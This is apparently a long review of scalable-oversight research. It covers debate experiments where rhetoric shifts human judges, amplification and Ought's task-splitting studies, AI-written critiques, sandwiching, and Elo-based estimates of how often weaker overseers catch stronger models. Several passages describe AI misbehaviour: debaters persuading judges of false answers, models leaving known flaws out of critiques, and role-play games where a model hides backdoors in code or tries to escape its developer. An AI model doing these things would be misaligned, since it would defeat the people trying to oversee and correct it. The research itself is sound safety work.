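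### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reported a direct test of rhetoric on human judges. The researchers used four detective puzzles with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had most often blamed. Both models described the scene, made their arguments and then gave rebuttals. The judges had not read the story, and the researchers told the models to stick to its facts.

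The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques. They applied each technique to the correct side in some debates and to the wrong side in others, to separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged a single debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the culprit.

| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side, in points | 95% interval |
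| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Rearranged facts to exploit first impressions | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal terms that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and gave an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

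Taken together, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (p = 0.002), enough to turn an even split among judges into a majority of about 59%. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, but only about 80 people judged debates with each one, so the experiment could easily have missed an 8.6-point effect from any of them. The verbosity result is harder to interpret than the others because the longer speeches contained an additional reason as well as more words.

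The researchers screened the debates before showing them to people. Six language models judged each one, and the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and an average attempt would probably have less effect. But training also selects for rhetoric that works, and it could search through far more attempts than this study did.

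A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and kept the other side's from the original debate, so nobody pointed out false dilemmas or empty jargon. The experiment shows that people respond to rhetoric in something that looks like a debate, but it doesn't test Irving and colleagues' answer that an opponent would expose it. Only one side in each debate used the techniques, whereas two debaters trained to win presumably both would. If rhetoric helps honest and dishonest debaters equally, much of its effect might cancel out.

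Noticing the manipulation may have helped some participants resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. That would be encouraging for debate, where an opponent might point out the rhetoric. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

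The judges' overall accuracy is more worrying than the shift. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average of about 52%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The large gap between the two orders looks like Kovařík and Carey's warning sign. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, which may have differed in difficulty. Model judges may also respond to order differently, since Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such judges can favour the second speaker.

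### Which version has support

The rhetoric version of the prediction has the most direct support from human judges, but only for rhetoric that goes unanswered. In the reading experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as debaters' win rates rose, contrary to the stronger claim that judges become less accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Those debaters won partly by finding genuine quotations that the judge could trust. In the detective stories, the two sides mostly disagreed about what the facts meant, and quotations could rarely settle those disagreements.

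This difference may explain why the results conflict. Better debaters give judges more checkable evidence when they need it to win, but style can decide the outcome when the judge has to choose between two interpretations. Participants' explanations in Liu and colleagues' study fit this account. Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. However, Liu and colleagues did not tell anyone what to focus on, and some stories may have had clearer physical evidence than others.

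If this account is right, the favourable results may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests only subjects where a correct answer can be verified. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses mathematics problems, and warns that value judgments and questions with no clear right answer may behave differently. Even on the mathematics problems, the critic overwhelmed a model judge until the researchers limited the critic's word count. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, and found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour. That might give honest debaters an edge, but the judge was a language model and the questions had no correct answers, so the study could not measure accuracy.

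There is less evidence that belief bias is a general obstacle. In Carro and colleagues' experiment on little-known technologies, debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, while consultancy only made people more confident. However, few people are strongly attached to their beliefs about supersonic aircraft, and the benefit of debate was less clear for people sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19.

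The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 showed that able people often fail to follow expert disputes, even with an hour to spend. But it goes too far to claim that lay judges can't follow them at all, since model judges have made good use of a single objection that they could check, on puzzles they could rarely solve themselves. None of these experiments involved a gap as wide as the one between the Poincaré conjecture and a judge who can't learn calculus.

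Whether debate rewards persuasion over truth is still an open question for human judges. None of these studies combined training debaters to persuade people, letting each side answer the other's rhetoric, and tracking accuracy as the debaters improved.

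## Amplification, task decomposition and AI-written critiques

In iterated amplification, a separate copy of the model answers each subquestion, and a person combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that these copies have no side to defend, whereas a debater answers the judge's subquestions while defending a position on the main question. Amplification depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small pieces that can each be done without seeing the whole problem.

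### How the loop works

1. A person receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of the current model replies. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, because training needs far more examples than people could supply.
3. This imitator works through many more questions with copies of the current model.
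4. The main model learns to give, in one step, the answers that the imitator and the copies reached together.
5. The improved model takes over as the assistant, and the loop repeats.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that they can answer without help. The model learns to answer those, which lets the person split slightly harder questions into ones the model can answer. Copies of the model don't have to work together efficiently, because even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to imitate.

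Suppose every question splits into three. After the first round, the model imitates one person working alone. After the second, it imitates a person with three assistants, each as good as a person, which makes four people. The total is 13 after the third round and 29,524 after the tenth. Nobody assembles this team, because each round adds only one level of splitting. The trained model may also reach its answers in a completely different way.

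Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Unaided human judgment may be poor, and evidence about how well a system works takes ten years to arrive. Part of the split might look like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - How many passengers can each carry on the busiest routes?
    - Which groups of users would each serve badly?
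  - Which costs less?
    - What did similar projects cost to build, and how does this one differ?
    - What will maintenance cost each year?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Suppose the copies working on costs estimate that design A would cost $2 billion to build and $50 million a year to maintain, while design B would cost $1.5 billion and $90 million. Over 30 years A is cheaper, at $3.5 billion against $4.2 billion. But if whoever combines these figures discounts future spending by 10% a year, B is slightly cheaper. Choosing the discount rate is partly a value judgment, and so is the top-level choice between a cheaper system and a more useful one. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn such judgments from the way people combine answers, while it learns to estimate costs.

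### The hope that alignment survives each round

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compared the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network's predictions to search ahead for good moves, then trains the network to predict the search's results. A game of Go has a winner, which gives the program an outside check on its progress, but in amplification the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines the replies.

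If the first model does what its user wants and every round preserves that, the last model will too, however capable it is. For this to hold, a model trained to imitate a trustworthy team must not pick up aims of its own, and a team of trustworthy copies must itself be trustworthy. People must also be able to keep using better assistants to answer harder questions. One reader of Christiano's comparison thought making the training step safe would be the hardest part.

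OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that a person must be able to identify the smaller parts of any piece of a task and do the smallest pieces unaided. Someone defending a computer network, for instance, could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and combinations of the two. One of the smallest pieces would be judging whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

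### Five tasks with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks that a short program could split perfectly:

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Splits requested in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated shuffling | Where is an item after up to 63 identical shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Linked definitions | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find those variables' values, then combine them | 6,000 |
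| Pattern search | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Connected groups | Which label belongs to this point's group? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |

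The model learned all five tasks without seeing the correct answers to whole questions. It needed at most modestly more training steps than a model that learned from the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. It used only 6,000 to 24,000 examples per task of how to split a question, far less supervision than the tens of millions of examples used to learn directly from answers.

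The experiment also tested whether errors would accumulate. If an answer depends on three subanswers that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, it will be right about 86% of the time. An answer that depends on three of those answers will be right only about 63% of the time. In the shuffling task, the model was always a little less accurate than the team it was imitating, and the team was a little less accurate on each harder level. Further training kept these losses small. But the smallest questions always received correct answers, whereas people's judgments would sometimes be wrong.

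Because a program split the tasks, the experiments could not show whether people can split real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier splits people would make. OpenAI planned to involve people later. The experiments tested whether capability grows, but they could not test whether alignment survives because the tasks allowed no conflict between the model's goals and its supervisors' goals.

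### What Ought found when people worked on fragments

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether people could split tasks in this way. Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. In six of them, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of the work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split. The groups therefore finished only a few, and Ought published no accuracy rate. It called the experiments exploratory and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard."

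In a looser test called Relay, programmers spent ten minutes each on a mathematical puzzle and left notes and code for the next player. After 281 turns and about 47 hours of work, they had solved four of 40 puzzles. A puzzle would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes, but 15 of the puzzles got fewer than five turns. In one chain of 41 players, nobody found a one-line bug. Relay was also a poor test of factored cognition, because every player could see the whole problem and had to spend part of the ten minutes catching up.

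In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game about music reviews. Two experts had read a review, and one of them was trying to convince a judge of a wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge chose between their replies in the same way, so the game resembled a debate with a new judge at every step.

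These trees also grew too large. One reached 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and was still unfinished after two months. Good strategies didn't emerge from play, although Ought had expected them to, and careless mistakes let the dishonest expert win. Ought gave no accuracy figure for this game either, and wrote that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably.

The one experiment with published accuracy figures used film reviews. Ought (2020) asked experts to write a claim about a review and support it with quotations, and other experts chose quotations to rebut it. About half the claims were true. In the deeper version, subclaims linked the quotations to the main claim, and each judge saw only one step of the argument. If the judges' combined rating for any step fell below a cut-off, the whole claim counted as false.

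| What judges evaluated | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| Separate steps with subclaims | 69% | 42% | 91% |

The gain is less secure than it looks, partly because Ought chose the cut-offs separately for each version after seeing the results. With other reasonable settings, the deepest version's accuracy fell to 59% or 55%. Ought had only 49 complete trees, and judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought concluded that splitting could expose some bad arguments, but the results did not show whether the extra level helped.

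One of the failures shows what splitting a task can lose. The false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists was supported with quotations calling them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review would have understood this, but the clues to their age were scattered through it, and no short quotation could correct the impression.

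Ought (2020) announced that it had ended these experiments in late 2019 and built Elicit, a tool for forecasters. A reader of Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups. The experiments showed that splitting tasks adds a lot of overhead for inexperienced people, but they did not last long enough to show whether practised teams could make it reliable.

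### Recursive reward modelling and book summaries

Recursive reward modelling uses assistants to help evaluate work instead of producing it. People first train a model using their unaided ratings. That model then helps them rate a second model on a harder task, the second helps them rate a third, and so on. For the transit system, people might train one assistant to estimate construction costs and another to predict delays, then use both to judge proposals from a model that designs whole systems. That model would learn from the ratings, so it could find a design that no person or assistant would have thought of. Amplification by imitation can't do this directly, because the model copies the answers of the existing team.

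Training with rewards brings back the risk of reward hacking. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists two requirements for Leike and colleagues' scheme. The feedback must be good enough for the learned reward to be accurate on the work the model actually produces, and people must be able to detect deceptive behaviour in both the reward model and the agent.

In the closest large experiment, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each stage, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could do this quickly because they checked each summary against the text it was based on, without reading the novel.

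The summaries were sensible but usually worse than human ones, and matched their quality for only about 5% of books. They often left out important details or missed the wider context, much as Ought's judges had with the film reviews. Unlike the algorithmic tests, the experiment used human feedback on a long task. But a fixed procedure divided the text, so nobody had to work out how to split an unfamiliar problem. The parts of a novel also come in order, unlike those of most research questions.

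### Critiques and invented faults

In the simplest kind of assisted evaluation, one assistant points out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, including flaws that other people had planted. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and could use them to improve their own summaries.

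The same study compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well their critiques revealed the difference. Even large models seemed to have knowledge that they left out of their critiques. This limits oversight because a supervisor can't check a flaw that the critique omits. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the study also found larger models' outputs harder to criticise. Better critics may therefore only offset the added difficulty of checking better models.

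*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug, and a model learned to write critiques pointing out such bugs. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model critics also found hundreds of errors in training examples that people had rated flawless.

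The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. The researchers could make a critic more thorough or more cautious, and a more thorough one found more real bugs but also reported more false ones, so there was no single rate of false reports. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. But false reports could mislead people into mistakes they would not otherwise have made.

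These studies are good evidence that critiques help people check work they could probably have checked with more time. Their critics learned to find flaws, while the critics in the mathematics debates were rewarded for winning and relied more on false objections. Neither OpenAI study built the series of assistants that Leike and colleagues proposed, in which one critic helps train a more capable one over many rounds.

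### Objections to splitting problems

The most detailed early criticism of amplification, from 2018, was that a team of trustworthy copies may not itself be trustworthy. If each person in a vast office followed instructions for one step of a computer program, the program could be planning something terrible. Their good intentions would make no difference, because none of them would understand what the whole program was doing.

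Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy whole. The plan relied on the narrower claim that systems become dangerous when some process optimises for the wrong thing. Developers would start with weak models that weren't optimising for the wrong thing, combine them in ways that didn't introduce such optimisation, and repeat. Christiano accepted that if the combined models ended up running a harmful search of their own, the scheme would face the original problem again. The disagreement was therefore about whether developers can gain enough capability by combining models without setting up such a search.

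The same critic doubted that the capability would appear at all, and asked whether people who start out knowing only arithmetic, and who work for one day each, could jointly invent a method that requires a deep understanding of calculus. Passing notes might not help if no one person ever understood enough to see what was needed. Christiano proposed settling the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment. Ought attempted this, but its work never reached problems as difficult as the calculus example.

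Another objection was that training a model to imitate a trustworthy person might not make the model trustworthy. A perfect imitation would be trustworthy, but a model able to produce one might have to be more capable than the person, and therefore already dangerous. An imperfect imitation might look right while containing something harmful that nobody could detect. Christiano did not expect perfect imitation either. He proposed having a stronger team inspect the weaker model's reasoning as well as its answers, and using other techniques to find situations in which the model might behave badly. He considered both of these hard unsolved problems, separate from the question of whether splitting up tasks works.

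In 2022, a critic with experience in technology companies argued that ordinary working life had already refuted factored cognition, because well-meaning colleagues still misunderstand one another and projects fail where one person's part meets another's. An engineer similarly described designing hardware in teams of ten, where everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else. The best fix for a laser problem might be a software change, which a laser specialist working alone would never discover. The 2022 critic also worried that in a huge tree of people, the most compelling messages would travel furthest whether or not they were true, which would bring back the problem of persuasion even if nobody intended to persuade.

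Other researchers replied that companies are a poor guide because copies of one model need not compete for promotion, and developers can teach them an elaborate way of working together once instead of training each new employee. The critic answered that small companies whose staff share a goal still struggle to coordinate. Shared goals probably make coordination somewhat easier, but they don't help when nobody knows which facts another part of the team will need, as in the film reviews. Splitting a question can also produce subquestions that the model cannot answer, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument.

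Everyone in these exchanges accepted that some problems split well. Amplification requires more than that, because one important subproblem that people cannot split may spoil the whole answer.

### Whether anyone has run the full loop

Nobody appears to have published a run of the full amplification loop, in which people split open-ended questions and each new model learns from a team built around the previous one, on a frontier model. The published experiments each cover part of the loop. Christiano and colleagues repeated the training loop without people, Ought used people but trained no model on their work, and Wu and colleagues trained on human feedback with a fixed method of splitting tasks. The hope that alignment survives many rounds is untested.

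Many AI systems in 2026 divide large jobs among copies of a model, but this differs from iterated amplification because a model usually decides how to split the job, and the aim is to finish it rather than to produce training data that people have reason to trust. Developers also train models on the results of work that takes longer or uses more computation. When they use a test or an answer key to select the successful attempts, the process resembles AlphaGo Zero, which had an outside check on its progress. A team of agents that completes a software project with the help of automatic tests is therefore only weak evidence that splitting would give reliable answers to questions like the choice of transit system, where no test can catch a bad split.

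## Sandwiching as a measure of progress

The experiments on debate, task splitting and critiques used different tasks, judges and scores, so it is hard to tell from them whether oversight is improving. Ajeya Cotra proposed a common design in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The main example was GPT-3, a language model that contained a vast amount of information about illness and its treatment. By default, it imitated a random internet user instead of giving the best health advice it could. Cotra asked how people with less of this information could get the model's best advice and tell when they had succeeded.

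In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model on a task they can't do or check unaided. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it reliably. Experts check the outcome at the end but give the non-experts no help.

In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers train a model to write short functions. People who can't code then try to get the same performance from the model by some other method, and any shortfall shows how much worse their supervision is. In another, the people supervising an English–French translation model are fluent in one language and have only a dictionary for the other. They could split up the work or train other models to help them.

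Cotra expected that researchers could start immediately with existing models, and that funders and other researchers could judge the results more easily than theoretical work. A good method shouldn't need much more human effort for a model 10 or 100 times larger. Cotra was less confident about the particular projects, and very uncertain whether such work would help with a model that behaves well in training so that it can do harm later.

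One reader gave 80% odds that solving the problem in a way that works across subjects would require a major conceptual advance. The reader compared the problem to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together. People have done this for centuries, but an owner who is also an expert in contract law still usually gets a better contract. Cotra agreed that this might be true, but thought that trying to solve the problem could lead to the advance.

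### The first sandwiching experiment

In the full design that Bowman and colleagues set out in 2022, the supervisors work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts evaluate it only after that. The goal is a method that supervisors can get right on the first attempt, because no experts will be able to correct them once models surpass everyone.

Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, multiple-choice questions mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used the QuALITY stories, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave participants five minutes for each.

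Five people worked on each task. The researchers left one person in each group out of the results because they outperformed the model unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). The others answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation if they suspected it was stuck on a mistake. After each answer, the software showed them the correct one.

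| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 written lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

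Individuals with the model's help scored about 10 points higher than the model's best unaided result on both tasks. This closed about 40% of the gap to the expert estimate on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some checked whether the model contradicted itself by asking about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. For the QuALITY stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

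The assisted participants also became overconfident. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. This overconfidence matters more than overall accuracy because a supervisor without an answer key has to decide when to trust a result.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that sandwiching was practical with existing models, and that those models could help people with hard questions. They did not think chatting would be good enough to supervise more capable systems. Showing participants the right answers had removed one of the hardest parts of the problem, recognising when a method has become reliable. Removing the two strongest participants made it harder to notice cases where the model's help was useless. Multiple-choice questions are also common online, so the model probably had some training on this kind of task.

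### What a usable metric needs

For an oversight score to mean the same thing in different experiments and years, the experts at the top of the sandwich must be reliably right. The 93.5% for QuALITY was measured with people who had read the stories without a time limit, but the 90% for MMLU was the benchmark makers' guess at how a committee of experts would do. Another reader of Cotra's post doubted that sandwiching could work for moral questions, because people can disagree about those without anyone being mistaken.

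Researchers must also know the gap between the supervisors and the model, and preferably keep it fixed. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the gap depended on who took part. The two excluded participants did not need the model, so with five people like them there would have been no gap to study. A newer model would also change the gap. If assisted people scored higher the following year, the supervision method might have improved, or the model might have known more of the answers. Sandwiching cannot separate these explanations because it has no unit for the size of the gap.

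A fair baseline is the better of the people alone and the model alone. This standard is demanding, since *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two. Bowman and colleagues' participants met it on both tasks. However, a vote among assisted people should be compared with a vote among unassisted people, not with one person alone. On MMLU, four people voting without help did about as well as the model's best result, so assistance added 12 points to the vote, rather than the 21 points between the assisted vote and one unassisted person.

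*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It applies the sandwich design to people who want a website but can't specify it fully. The method divides the job into small parts and has the user choose or rank options for each. The score is the share of requirements in a hidden target document that the model's specification satisfies.

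The paper reports that its method scored 0.554, which is 54% higher than the 0.359 scored by an open-ended conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The improvement is 19% over Google's coding tool, which scored 0.464 without asking the user anything. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method scored 0.618 and Anthropic's coding tool 0.597.

Zhou and colleagues describe the results as expert-level documents produced by non-experts. However, in the main results a language model played the non-expert, another model graded the documents, and models had written the target documents. The researchers also ran smaller checks with real people. Simulation makes it practical to repeat sandwiching experiments often, but the expert standard is then only as reliable as the models that replace the experts.

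### The agent score difference

A judge can be accurate without supervising anything, by deferring to a model that is usually right. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use the name OpenTrust for the extreme case, in which the judge always believes the model. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time.

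They proposed measuring how much a protocol favours a model that tells the truth. Their agent score difference (ASD) is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability it assigns to the false answer after the model argues for that instead. These come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge fully believes the model whether it is honest or lying.

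The researchers tried the metric on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and stronger models, some of them with a calculator, did the arguing. These scores use a different formula, with a maximum of 2:

| Protocol | ASD |
| --- | --- |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no opponent or questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

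The judge did only slightly better with debate than alone, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration. In consultancy, where the judge could question the adviser, it did much worse than when it read a single argument, perhaps because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead. Beating consultancy is therefore weak evidence that a protocol works, at least with this judge.

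ASD makes protocols easier to compare and lets the unaided judge serve as a baseline. But it still requires known correct answers, and it assumes that a model told to lie behaves like one that lies without being told to. Because ASD is an average, a protocol could also score well and still let through an occasional disastrous lie, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too.

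### Relating oversight to an Elo gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put a number on the capability gap using Elo ratings. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. In their games, a model called the Guard tries to stop or expose another called Houdini:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

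With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If the Guard is rated 1,000 and Houdini 1,400, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins one game in 11, or about 9%. If Houdini leads by 200 points, the Guard wins about 24% of games.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding and finding backdoors in code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its developer. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debater is Houdini. On a test of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but were no better at fooling judges as debaters. On a set of yes-or-no questions, more capable models were not much better in either role.

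In the backdoor game, general ability helped Houdini more than it helped the Guard. More capable models were better at producing working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues also calculated whether oversight could work in a chain, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed. If the final model is 400 points ahead of the trusted model and neither role has an advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed only 24% × 24%, or about 6%. If the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps 76% × 76%, or about 58%. A chain therefore helps only when the supervisor's job is easier than the deceiver's.

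At a general gap of 400 points, the best chain had an estimated success rate of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the escape game. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate has the highest rate. But 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games.

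These estimates combine results from single games and assume that the fitted trends continue, and nobody ran a whole chain. The researchers also prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect style, so they are an imprecise measure of the capability gap. Still, this approach measures the gap on a scale, which sandwiching does not.

### When models pass the experts

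Sandwiching works only while the experts are better than the model. Researchers built GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, partly to make such experiments possible. People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions. Bowman explained in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that debate needed questions on which careful judges would still depend on the debaters after hours of work with internet access.

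*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts scored 34% on the full set of 448 questions, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed. A harder subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

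When GPQA came out in 2023, GPT-4 with web search scored 39%, and Bowman thought models were still too weak to debate the questions. By September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among its legacy evaluations. The expert scores are for the full set, so they are not directly comparable with these. But when a model gets 95% of the questions right, a supervisor has very little to correct. Models were good enough to debate these questions, but not to answer nearly all of them, for less than three years.

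Once a model is more accurate than the experts, using their answers to grade supervision can penalise good supervisors. Suppose the experts are right on 74 questions out of 100 and the model on 95. A supervisor who got every question right would score only 74, while one who gave the same answers as the experts, including the 26 wrong ones, would score 100.

People may also have less to add as models improve. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that human raters were more accurate than a model only where the model's confidence was low. The model's confidence was high on most examples, and on those it beat every form of human rating.

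Researchers can replace the experts with tests. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks (EconoTimes, *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions*, 2026). Hidden tests could show this even though the experts' own solutions were worse. However, where good tests exist, developers can train on them directly, so they have less need for scalable oversight.

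Another approach is to ask experts only which answers they can rule out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) does this for problems that span several specialties, where no single expert knows the answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient might still be sure that the heart is not the cause. People can then help to score a wider range of questions, but only as long as their partial judgments are more reliable than the model's.

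Researchers can also use a weaker model as the supervisor instead of non-expert people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* credits the sandwiching idea and does this, with an answer key in place of the experts. Researchers can then make the gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised model as wide as they like, but whether the results apply to human supervisors depends on small models making the same kinds of mistakes as people.

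### What laboratories report in 2026

No laboratory or institute appears to publish a sandwiching score, an ASD or an Elo-based success rate and update it as new models come out. The Google DeepMind study of debate training measured the judge's correlation with the truth and the PGR, Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, and Zhou and colleagues counted satisfied requirements. The tasks also differ, so these results cannot show whether oversight is keeping pace with capability.

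Evidence from everyday use is also limited. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) describes progress in limited scenarios and reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories may use these methods without saying so, but then outsiders have no results to measure.

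## Weak-to-strong generalization in the 2023 experiments

The weak-to-strong experiments that Burns and colleagues published in 2023 use a small model in place of people and a large one in place of superhuman AI, so unlike sandwiching, they need no human participants. The paper was the first from OpenAI's Superalignment team. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 and moved its remaining members to other research, according to Fortune (2024).

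A strong model trained on flawed labels could learn the intended task, or it could learn to reproduce the labeler's mistakes. Suppose a weak model sorts film reviews into positive and negative but misses sarcasm. A strong model trained on its labels might learn to identify whether the reviewer liked the film, and so get the sarcastic reviews right, or it might learn to predict how someone who misses sarcasm would label the review. The second rule fits the labels better, and training rewards fitting the labels.

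Researchers hope that weak labels will be enough because the strong model may already have the relevant ability from pretraining. If it has already learned to tell praise from complaint from vast amounts of text, the labels only have to elicit that ability. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that a model that can write a complicated program can probably also detect, to some extent, whether the program does what the user asked.

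### The three training runs

For each task, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models, meaning that they trained them further on that task, in three runs:

1. Weak supervisor: a small model trains on the true answers to half of the questions, then labels the other half.
2. Strong student: a large model trains on those labels and never sees the true answers.
3. Strong ceiling: the same large model trains on the true answers instead, to show the best it can do.

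The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to a factor of about ten million. While developing their methods, the researchers held back GPT-4 itself and about half of the language datasets, so they had less opportunity to tune the methods to the final tests.

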